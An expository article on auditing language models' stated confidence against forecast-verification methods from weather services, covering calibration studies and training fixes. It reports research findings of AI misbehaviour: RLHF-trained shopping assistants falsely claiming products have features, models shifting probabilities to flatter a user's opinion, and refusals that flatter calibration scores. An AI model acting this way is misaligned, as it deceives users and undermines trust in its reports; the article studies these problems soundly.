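*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in three tuned models. The average rank correlations were only 0.19 to 0.34, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. The researchers then trained each model to state its token probability as its confidence. The average gap between the two fell from 9.9 points to 5.0 for Gemma 2 but rose from 23.0 to 48.9 for Mistral. The change may have been easy for Gemma 2, since both of its measures were already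 mostly above 90%.

Probes do not settle which signal reflects what the model really believes. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which the internal direction that tracked accuracy was nearly at right angles to the one that tracked stated confidence, so a change along one would barely affect the other. In its own tests on Qwen2.5 (7B), the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept during a conversation. It also describes an experiment in which stated confidence measured commitment more than belief, since it predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

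Another difficulty is that the probe trained on TriviaQA no longer gave accurate probabilities on mathematics problems, though it could still rank answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect errors that stated confidence missed, but it warns that being able to read a model's internal state does not mean being able to predict its behaviour.

Some evidence, however, suggests that a model's stated confidence is more than an improvised reply to the question "how sure are you?" *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) argues that a model assesses its confidence automatically while it produces an answer, then stores the result until someone asks for it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes were usually better calibrated after the model had answered than before, which fits an assessment that develops along with the answer.

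Models contain information about their own errors that their answers omit. But researchers have to derive a calibrated probability from that information, whereas the Weather Channel's computer had already produced one.

### Do models favour welcome news?

Wet bias overstates the chance of a particular event, rain, whereas overconfidence in an answer doesn't favor any particular event. A model that is too confident when it predicts rain may be just as overconfident when it predicts dry weather. To compare models with weather services more closely, researchers need to test the models on events that people hope for or dread.

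In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) had models read the beginning of a conversation and give the probability of a particular ending. The conversations included arguments between Wikipedia editors, appeals for charity and negotiations over camping supplies. For unwelcome endings, such as a personal attack or a refusal to donate, GPT-4's forecasts were too low by about 11 percentage points and Llama-2-chat 70B's by about 6. Across all outcomes, both models' forecasts were too low by only about one point.

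The researchers suggest, but did not test, that preference training teaches models to underestimate conflict because raters dislike answers about it. The 7B version of Llama-2-chat also had preference training, but it underestimated unwelcome endings by only 0.4 points. Zephyr 7B, which learned from the outputs of larger models, underestimated them by 10.6 points. Preference training alone is therefore not enough to produce the bias, and a model may acquire it from another model's outputs.

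A training experiment comes closer to showing a cause. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had private information about whether the cheapest item had it. The table shows how often an assistant based on Llama 3 (8B) claimed that the item had the feature.

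| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant's instructions contained the correct information, so no probe was needed. That makes this case a closer match to the Weather Channel's computer draft than any of the probe results. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the token probabilities as an internal estimate. After RLHF, the assistants' claims depended much less on that estimate. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

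The experiment simulated a shop and trained assistants specifically to please the customer, so commercial assistants may be much less affected. The assistants in the experiment also made claims without stating probabilities. But the results show that rewarding an assistant for customer satisfaction can lead it to give false good news.

False good news is the opposite of a wet bias, since rain is usually bad news and the Weather Channel overstated its likelihood. Both could still come from pleasing an audience, because the two audiences judge at different times. Weather viewers learn the outcome the next day and resent surprise rain, so they may reward pessimism. Someone who rates an assistant's answer on the spot hasn't yet discovered that the product lacks the promised feature, and may reward optimism.

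### A test of optimism that measures something else

The largest recent test of this kind is by Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*. They asked 16 models about 60 invented situations, such as someone taking an exam. In one version the model gave the probability of success, and in another the probability of failure. They calculated

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and called a positive result optimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 to +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, at −5.1 and −7.7.

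The score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it does not really measure optimism. A model that gives success and failure 60% each scores +20, although it favours neither, while one that gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero, even if 90% is far too high. A positive average means that the model's probabilities for two mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100% on average.

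A model that tends to overstate the chance of whichever outcome the question names has a real fault. The fault resembles wet bias in one way, because someone who asks about the chance of rain will get too high a number. Unlike wet bias, it also inflates the number for someone who asks about the chance of a dry day.

Comparing base and tuned models is more useful. Tuning lowered the score in all five pairs from the Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9. Tuning clearly affects how these models assign probabilities, but if raters everywhere had the same taste and that taste were the main cause, both families' scores should have moved in the same direction.

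Cho and Koshiyama also changed "a person" in the scenarios to "you" or "your friend". The scores of the two models they tested changed by less than 2 points, which they take as evidence against sycophancy. This evidence is weak because the user had not expressed a view for the model to agree with.

### Probabilities that follow the user's opinion

Suppose a model puts the chance of a deal at 70%, then raises it to 95% when the user says they expect one. The model may be flattering the user, but some increase would be reasonable if the user might know something. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by attributing the same opinion to the user in some prompts and to an unnamed third party in others. If the model's estimate moves more when the opinion is the user's, the extra movement is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

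They found such extra movement in forecasts of conversations and in judgements about morality and cultural norms. They call the stated probabilities "behavioral commitments" and make no claim about what the models believe.

The effect did not always make the probabilities worse. Atwell and colleagues also asked each model how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without the outcome, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how far the evidence should have moved the model's probability. For example, if a model starts at 50% and estimates that the evidence is four times as likely with a deal as without one, it should move to 80%. If it moves only to 60%, and the user's optimism pushes it to 75%, flattery has by luck brought it closer to the right number.

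Other results suggest that models do not treat a user's opinion as ordinary evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and this rate varied by at most 4.4 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. An expert's opinion is better evidence than a beginner's, so it should have counted for more. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) found a stronger bias in forecasting conversations than in answering questions, and that users may reduce the bias by expressing doubt about their own suggestion.

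A weather service publishes one forecast for everyone, but a model can skew its forecast differently for different users. If an event has a 50% chance, it can give 70% to users who hope the event happens and 30% to users who fear it. If the two groups are the same size, the average forecast is correct even though each user's forecast is off by 20 percentage points.

### Is medical advice too cautious?

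We would most expect something like a wet bias in medical triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Missing an emergency is far worse than sending a healthy person to hospital, so a model could avoid blame by exaggerating the danger. Recent tests do not show that models generally do this.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* collected 150 answers from each of three models to questions about breathing problems. It counted advice that was too urgent as over-triage and advice that was not urgent enough as under-triage.

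| Model | Over-triage | Under-triage | Under-triage in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

Two of the three models recommended too little urgency more often than too much. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used written cases in Japanese, also found that the model it tested repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action when the symptoms called for it.

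Models show signs of excess caution in narrower settings. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used real emergency-department conversations and found that words such as "bleeding", "trauma" and "pain" often led models to rate minor conditions as urgent. When important context was missing, they tended to underrate urgency. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models generally recognized emergencies well but more often confused cases for a routine appointment with cases for observation at home. Half of its cases were emergencies, so a model that always advised going straight to hospital would have been right half the time.

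Even a clear excess of urgent advice would not amount to a wet bias, because sending someone to hospital can be the right decision when the chance of an emergency is only 10%. For a proper comparison, researchers would need to ask the models for the probability of an emergency and check it against the eventual diagnoses.

### Policy or side effect

The Weather Channel avoided 50% forecasts because it had decided that users would misunderstand them. There is no comparable evidence that any AI company decided its assistant should overstate its confidence. Companies do choose to train on people's preferences, but that choice could produce overconfidence without anyone wanting it.

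In a middle case, a company learns of a side effect and leaves it in place. The Weather Channel may have done this with its editing tool. OpenAI knew by 2023 that tuning had damaged GPT-4's calibration but released the model anyway. To its credit, OpenAI published the evidence itself, whereas outsiders had to measure the Weather Channel's wet bias.

Some researchers ask whether the model itself has an intention. Liang and colleagues borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu had applied the word to language models based on the designers' intent, because they hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues instead propose looking at a system's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritizes.

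They measure this by correlating a model's internal estimates with its claims. A strong positive correlation indicates sincerity, a strong negative one lying, and one near zero indifference to the truth. RLHF moved their shopping assistants towards indifference. The distinction is useful, but the reward for satisfied customers already explains the change, and calling the result an intention does not help predict anything further.

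For a single decision, an intended skew affects the user the same way as an unintended one. Someone who cancels a picnic because of an inflated 20% chance of rain misses the picnic whether a manager or an editing tool inflated the number.

Whether the skew is deliberate matters more for what the user does next. A deliberate skew is a reason to distrust the company's other numbers, and the company can end it by changing its policy. An unintended skew may persist even when the developer wants to remove it. It may also change with every round of training, as the opposite shifts in the Qwen and Llama families suggest. A user who has learned to read one model's "90%" as 70% may have to learn a new correction for the next release.

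## Can forecast verification audit the confidence that models express?

Forecast verification can audit the confidence that models express on short questions with checkable answers. For each Weather Channel forecast, Bickel and Kim needed only the published probability and whether it rained. An auditor of a language model needs the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already provide both. The reliability diagram and its 99% band then work as they do for rain forecasts.

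The inputs are harder to get for language models, though. Meteorologists do not choose which days to forecast, they state their forecasts as numbers, and a rain gauge shows whether it rained. Someone auditing a model has to choose the questions, grade the answers, and often convert a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" into a number.

### The procedure

1. Fix the event. For a quiz it is "this answer is correct", and the auditor decides beforehand how precise an answer must be, since "the 1920s" is more likely to be right than "1923".
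2. Choose questions that match a particular use, such as legal research or homework, and sort them by subject before the model sees them.
3. Put each question to the model and record its confidence, noting whether this is a token probability, a stated percentage or a phrase.
4. Grade the answers without seeing the confidence, so that a sure-sounding answer gets no benefit of the doubt.
5. Plot accuracy against confidence, show how many answers lie behind each point, and find the points outside the band.
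6. Repeat the test with the same questions and wording on every saved version of the model, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning to preference training.

The diagram in step 5 needs a Brier score or a ranking measure beside it, because a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed one such ranking measure, how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. On realistic factual questions, this usually happened 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of the paper's examples, withholding the lowest-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of the correct answers.

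Only Step 6 bears on preference training. Suppose that on 400 questions the fine-tuned version states an average confidence of 82% and is right 74% of the time, while the preference-trained version states 91% and is right 76% of the time. Preference training has then increased overconfidence from 8 points to 15, even though accuracy rose.

Luck could account for some of those 7 points. To check, the auditor can draw 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recompute both gaps. Doing this a thousand times shows how far the difference could vary by chance. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this method, the paired bootstrap, to compare answers shown as the model's with answers shown as the user's. Using the same questions for both versions helps because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

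Base models are poor at stating percentages, so token probabilities are the better signal for a comparison that starts with the base model. From fine-tuning onwards, the auditor can also compare stated percentages and phrases that express confidence. If confidence rose between the fine-tuned model and the preference-trained one, that would show that preference training raised it, but not why.

### How many answers an audit needs

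The table applies Bickel and Kim's 99% band to a model that states the same confidence on every answer.

| Answers | Band at 90% confidence | Band at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±12.2 points | ±20.0 points |
| 100 | ±7.7 | ±12.6 |
| 400 | ±3.9 | ±6.3 |
| 1,500 | ±2.0 | ±3.3 |
| 6,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.6 |

A calibrated model that gives 400 answers at 90% confidence should get between 345 and 375 right. With only 40 answers, any score from 32 to a perfect 40 would pass, so a test of that size cannot reveal underconfidence.

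An audit needs an uncertainty band much narrower than the error it is meant to detect. Suppose a model states 90% confidence but is right 85% of the time. With 240 answers, the band extends just under 5 points on each side of the measured accuracy. That accuracy is about as likely to come out above 85% as below it, so the audit would detect the error only about half the time. Detecting it nine times out of ten takes about 600 answers, all at 90%. A test with a few hundred questions spread over several confidence levels can detect gross overconfidence, but not an error of a few points.

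Asking the same 40 questions ten times does not produce 400 independent answers. Meyer and colleagues had two models answer each question three more times. All three new answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. It is therefore safer to use the number of different questions in the formula than the number of answers. Claims from one long answer may not be independent either, since a model that has confused two people with the same name may get every claim wrong.

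### When a pooled record looks perfect

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 700 answers. It gets 95% of the 600 trivia answers right and 60% of the 100 legal answers right. In total, 570 plus 60, or 630, of the 700 answers are correct, which is 90%. The model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but a lawyer who relies on its stated confidence will get wrong answers 40% of the time.

Splitting the record by subject reveals both errors, which cancelled out in the pooled record. With 100 legal answers, the band is ±7.7 points, and the model's accuracy of 60% is far below it. With 600 trivia answers, the band is ±3.2 points, and the accuracy of 95% is above it, so the model is underconfident about trivia. The average gap across the two subjects, weighted by the number of answers, is 8.6 points.

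Pooling forecasts can hide differences in skill, so Bickel and colleagues split the forecasts they studied by season and by nine climate regions. In the cool season, the National Weather Service's next-day skill ranged from 28% in the west north central region to 52% in the Southeast. Even so, the agency outperformed the Weather Channel in all but three of the 54 combinations of region, season and lead time. The pooled ranking was therefore a fair summary, but they had to split the data to know this.

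There were enough weather forecasts to divide them into groups and verify each one separately. If an auditor divided 700 answers equally among the 57 subjects of MMLU, each subject would have about 12, and the band at 90% would be ±22 points. It makes more sense to choose a few large groups in advance, based on where errors would have different consequences or the model is likely to perform differently, and to collect enough answers for each.

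### Putting numbers on words

Weather services and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, solved part of the problem of vague wording by publishing tables that match words to probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how IPCC authors should treat uncertainty consistently. The table below combines the National Weather Service scale with the IPCC ranges as reproduced by GreenFacts, a website that summarizes scientific reports.

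| Wording | National Weather Service | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Slight chance | 20% | – |
| Chance | 30–50% | – |
| Likely | 60–70% | 66% or more |
| Very likely | – | 90–100% |
| Extremely likely | – | 95–100% |
| Virtually certain | – | 99–100% |
| No qualifier | 80–100% | Statement of fact |

The two scales define "likely" differently, which affects what an auditor can test. If rain followed 95% of the National Weather Service's "likely" forecasts, those forecasts would have greatly understated the chance of rain. If 95% of the IPCC's "likely" findings proved true, they would still fit its scale, because the range for "likely" includes the range for "very likely". An auditor could therefore show that the IPCC had overstated its findings, but would struggle to show that it had understated them. Definitions can also vary within one agency, since a National Weather Service fire-weather guide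 gives "slight chance" as 10–20%.

An auditor can easily impose a fixed scale on a language model by asking it to pick from a list of phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigned them evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. But a model that chose "very high" and was right 93% of the time would show a gap of 7 points only because the researchers had decided that "very high" meant 100%. Stating each phrase's value in the prompt would fix this, as the weather service does in its published table.

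However, it would not make the test resemble ordinary use. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models plain questions, at most about 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When they asked for the model's level of certainty, about 65% did. They catalogued 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of doubt across all the answers. A model may therefore be well calibrated when it has to choose from seven set phrases but poorly calibrated when it uses its own wording.

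For that open vocabulary, an auditor can base the numbers on how readers interpret each phrase. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its scale from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which averages the numbers people assign to 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". The list leaves out most of the expressions models use, and the words around a phrase can change its meaning.

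Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a much larger collection for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four leading models answer questions at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of the resulting sentences, and paid five people to score each one from 0 to 100. They then trained a small language model to predict the scores. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with nearly 14 when they asked GPT-5 to score the sentences.

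That accuracy is partly due to how the researchers cleaned the data. For each level of confidence, they kept only scores within one standard deviation of the average, and then only sentences with at least three scores left. This left about a quarter of the 50,000 scores and 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences. The filtering removed careless answers, but it must also have removed some honest disagreement, so the final scores make readers seem to agree more than they do. An audit of overconfidence depends most on sentences that express high confidence, and only 64 of those remained.

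A model's measured calibration can depend on whether it expresses confidence in words or as a percentage. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions, once telling it to express doubt where appropriate and once asking for a percentage. On SimpleQA, the percentages had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the words, 28.9 points against 34.2. The words had the lower error on NQ-Open (21.1 against 32.2) and PopQA (23.1 against 32.7). An auditor who tests only percentages therefore can't assume that the result holds for the model's prose.

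*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that any such number may reflect a learned style of speaking rather than the model's real uncertainty. This is a serious objection for researchers who want to know what a model has computed, but it matters less in an audit of what users are told, because users act on the confidence the model expresses, even if it is only a style.

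A single number for each phrase still hides the disagreement among readers. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents each phrase as a distribution, which can be fitted to a survey. Its example for "maybe" is a hump-shaped curve centred on 50%. A reliability diagram can use this curve directly to divide each "maybe" among its bins. About 15% goes to each of the 40–50% and 50–60% bins, and smaller shares go to the bins further out.

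This changes what the ECE measures. Suppose a model attaches "maybe" to every answer and exactly half the answers are right. If "maybe" means 50%, the model's ECE is zero. Under Wang and colleagues' formula it is about 19 points, because a reader who takes "maybe" to mean 30% is 20 points off, as is one who takes it to mean 70%. This is a reasonable measure of the trouble a vague word causes. But the model could lower the figure only by using a more precise word, so an auditor who reports it as plain miscalibration would be counting the vagueness of English as the model's error.

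A fixed scale suits a product whose developer controls the vocabulary and shows users the table. For ordinary chatbot prose, readers' average scores are a better basis for the main diagram, and the distributions of those scores show how much different readers would be misled. An auditor who trusts none of these methods can skip converting words to numbers and list how often the answers containing each word or phrase were right. For example, a user could learn that answers with "I think" were correct 62% of the time and use that figure without a scale.

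### What readers take from an answer

Most answers contain no phrase to convert, but the audit should still include them. Zhou and colleagues tested how people treat such answers in a game about the capitals of little-known countries. Each of 25 players saw a question and the opening words of a reply from an assistant called Marvin, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

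| Opening of the reply | Share of choices to rely on Marvin |
|---|---|
| Expressions of certainty, on average | 89% |
| Plain statements, on average | 86% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| Expressions of doubt, on average | 10% |

People relied on plain statements nearly as often as on openly certain ones, so an audit has to count plain statements as confident. But it should not plot them at 86%, because the share of people who relied on a statement is not a probability. Someone who relies on any answer that is probably right will treat 55% and 95% the same way. The shares are also rough, since one player in 25 shifts a share by 4 points, which may be why people relied on "very likely" less often than on "likely".

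The weather service's rule for unqualified forecasts is a practical substitute. If a plain statement means a probability of 80–100%, a model whose plain statements are right 70% of the time is overconfident by at least 10 points. The 80% limit is a convention, but the weather service has had to interpret plain statements for decades, and the limit fits how Zhou's players behaved.

In further versions of the game, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. When Marvin sounded sure only of correct answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. When it sounded sure of five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, they made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the last 30, although Marvin was calibrated by then. When it instead sounded doubtful about five correct answers, they made the right choice 66% of the time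 in the first 20 rounds but 98% in the last 30. The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded the worst-performing fifth of players as likely spammers, which may have removed some whom Marvin had misled.

Players were also more likely to rely on answers that expressed doubt when they came from the overconfident Marvin (9% of the time) than from the control version (3%), although all of those answers were wrong. How people interpret a phrase therefore depends partly on the speaker's record, so scores from people who read isolated sentences may not apply to people who have used a chatbot for months.

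Readers also respond to things that no list of phrases includes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, without any probabilities, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. For all three models, the token probabilities were much better calibrated than the participants' estimates. The token probabilities also ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% or 60% for the participants' estimates.

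In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and more confident in longer ones. Yet the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their rankings were correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only a short statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 9 words for the short statements.

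A longer answer can make a model sound more confident even if it adds no words like "certainly", and a program that scores only phrases would miss this. To catch it, people can read complete answers and estimate the chance that each is correct. Their estimates give a second curve on the reliability diagram, and the distance between the two curves shows how much calibration is lost between the model's computation and the reader.

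The readers' curve also depends on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of token probabilities, including many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right, and PaLM 2 got 50%. Participants who were used to easier questions may have overestimated the models partly because they didn't know how hard this set was. Telling participants the overall accuracy first would show how much of the gap remains when they know it.

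### Where a quiz differs from the weather

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model chooses the claim that an auditor will judge, so it can look better by giving a safer answer or refusing to answer. Suppose one model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right. Another refuses the 40 hardest, answers the other 60 with the same confidence, and gets 54 right. The second model is perfectly calibrated, but only on the 60 questions it answered.

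A careful auditor would therefore report the share of questions answered alongside the calibration error. Tao and colleagues leave refusals out when they calculate ECE but treat them as zero confidence when they measure ranking, which gives a model credit for refusing questions it would have got wrong. To compare two versions of a model on identical events, the auditor can ask for confidence in every option, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. This stops the model from choosing which events it is scored on, but it also means asking about answers the model would never have given.

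Whoever picks the questions also largely determines how often a model is right, whereas no forecaster can alter Chicago's long-run frequency of rain. If the 700 answers in the pooling example had included 100 on trivia and 600 on law, only 65% would have been right, and the same model would have looked 25 points overconfident. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the questions. The best remedy is to sample from the questions people ask in the use under study. If auditors add hard questions to fill the low end of the diagram, they can give those less weight when calculating an overall figure.

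Unlike tomorrow's weather, which cannot be in a forecaster's records, a published quiz may well be in a model's training text. The model may then recall the answers, so its high confidence may be justified on the test but too high on new questions. Fine-tuning data can also contain test questions, which would distort comparisons between training stages. Unpublished questions avoid this problem until they are published. Questions about events after the model's training avoid it completely and make the audit most like real forecasting, but the auditor has to wait for the outcomes. If neither is available, comparing the model's results on old questions and on new ones of similar difficulty would at least show whether familiarity helps.

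JWGFVR explains that meteorologists usually ignore rain gauge errors because they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. Grading errors may not be so small compared with the errors of a good model. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 400 answers and gets 380 right, but the grader wrongly rejects 4% of the correct ones. The measured accuracy falls to about 91%, which is below the band's lower limit of 92.2%, so the model fails the audit even though it is perfectly calibrated.

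Meyer and colleagues found wrong rejections at about that rate in DeepSeek Flash's answers. Longer texts were harder to grade. When they had one model check 100 of another's claims about famous people, it marked 20 as contradicted by Wikipedia, and a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts. Steyvers and colleagues had better results with short trivia answers, on which human and automatic grading agreed 97% of the time. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only make a model look better, so an auditor should also check a random sample of those marked right. Wang and colleagues' method can count an uncertain verdict as a fraction of a correct answer when even experts cannot settle the case.

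Unlike a published rain forecast, a model's stated confidence can also depend on how someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in two new ways, one of which was to ask for the chance that the answer was wrong and subtract it from 100%. The stated confidence changed by an average of 4.3 to 8.4 points, and for 4% to 9% of answers it crossed 80%, a threshold that could decide whether a user sees a warning. Those shifts are as large as many of the errors that auditors look for. Auditors should choose several wordings before seeing any results, use all of them and publish the spread. They should also record the exact model version, because an update may change the results.

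The Weather Channel also used only about a dozen values, so the clustering of models' confidence at a few values is less of an obstacle than it looks. The auditor can merge the rare values or leave them untested. At 100%, where the band has no width, the auditor can more usefully set a tolerance beforehand, such as one error in 100, and test whether the model's error rate exceeds it.

A rain forecast can be checked against whether it rained, but there is no agreed equivalent for longer texts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call calibration for open-ended answers an unsolved problem, because many different answers may be acceptable and a single text can be partly right. The obvious approach is to split the text into claims, but this can leave few errors to study. In Meyer and colleagues' biographies, only five of the 100 claims were clearly false, and the model's average confidence in those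 five was still 83%.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual calibration scores miss the most when models work as agents, which repeatedly decide whether to act, check something or ask for help. An auditor could treat each action as a forecast of an event such as "this change to the program passes its tests". But an agent that takes a thousand independent actions, each with a 99.9% chance of success, has only a 37% chance of completing them all without a failure. For forecasts of 99.9%, it takes about 6,600 independent actions to narrow the band of sampling error to a tenth of a percentage point.

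## What reduces the skew, and at what cost?

The easiest way to correct a skew is to use the results of the audit that found it. If a model's "90%" answers are right 70% of the time, the developer can publish that figure so users know to read 90% as 70%, or have software replace 90% with 70% before users see it. Neither step requires retraining the model or changes its answers.

### Reading one number as another

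People can learn such a correction without a table if they find out quickly which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants saw 50 answers and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. Those with an overconfident AI judged 55% of the first ten answers correctly and 87% of the last ten. In another group, the AI was probably right when its confidence was low, and 44% of these participants never did much better than guessing.

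The lesson was unusually easy to learn, though, because feedback was immediate and an ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to judge correctly whether its answer was right 97% of the time. Chatbots' confidence is far less informative, and their users often never find out whether the answers were right.

A developer can fit a correction more precisely. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used 200 exam questions to fit a correction to each of three versions of Qwen3 (8B), then tested it on 800 other questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 40% to 64%. Accuracy rose slightly, because this kind of correction can change which of the four options has the highest probability.

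If a model states the same number for cases with different probabilities, correcting that number afterward cannot separate them. The same is true of the forecaster who said 20% on days when the right forecast was 5%.

A table can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The answers it gives with 90% confidence will then be right less often when the questions are harder.

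| Share of all answers that are right | Share of "90%" answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 30% | 46% |

A developer who tested the model on the easiest of these sets would tell users to read 90% as 82%, and someone asking the hardest questions would still be badly misled. Publishing the 80% and the 40% would help more than publishing the 82%. Their ratio is 2, so users can take the odds that the model is right on their own kind of question and double them. Odds of 3 to 7 become 6 to 7, a probability of 46%.

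Even this repair assumes that the model uses "90%" in the same way on new questions. More elaborate corrections have failed when a similar assumption did not hold. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answers to trivia questions were right. The probe's expected calibration error was 1.9 points on more trivia questions, 21 on medical exam questions and 48 on a test of common sense.

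### Paying a model for honest confidence

Instead of correcting the number afterwards, a developer can train the model to state a better one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this with the logarithmic score, using reinforcement learning. The model answered a trivia question and then stated its confidence, c, from 0 to 10, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, the reward was

ln(c) if the answer was right, and ln(1 − c) if it was wrong

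If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for stating confidence c is p·ln(c) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − c). The slope, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only when c equals p, so the score is proper, like the Brier score. But it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, compared with 0.81 and 0.98 under the Brier score. At 100% confidence the Brier penalty is 1, but the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so the researchers capped confidence just short of 0% and 100%.

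The table shows results for Llama 3 (8B), which was trained only on trivia. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 34.6 | 2.3 | 59% | 86% |
| Medical exams | 44.8 | 11.5 | 51% | 66% |
| Common sense | 28.2 | 29.3 | 54% | 64% |

Accuracy on trivia stayed at 63%. Models trained with PPO-M and PPO-C had ECEs of 32.6 and 36.1 points on the same trivia test. A reward tied to the facts therefore reduced miscalibration far more on this test than these two methods, which correct preference rewards. The gain carried over only partly to new subjects. It also varied between models, and two versions of Qwen 2.5 still had ECEs of 13 to 15 points on trivia after training.

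Rewarding Doubt leaves the answers alone and trains only the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted to improve both at once. Their method, developed at MIT and called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if right, and −c² if wrong

Guo and colleagues later used the same reward in a different form. A model that has probability p of being right and reports that probability earns p² on average. This average rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly.

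The researchers trained Qwen2.5 (7B) on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
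| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point. It also made responses longer, because the model first wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. A typical response took 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model rewarded only for right answers. Without the analysis, RLCR needed only 113 tokens, but its ECE rose to 9 points. A company that pays per token may prefer that tradeoff.

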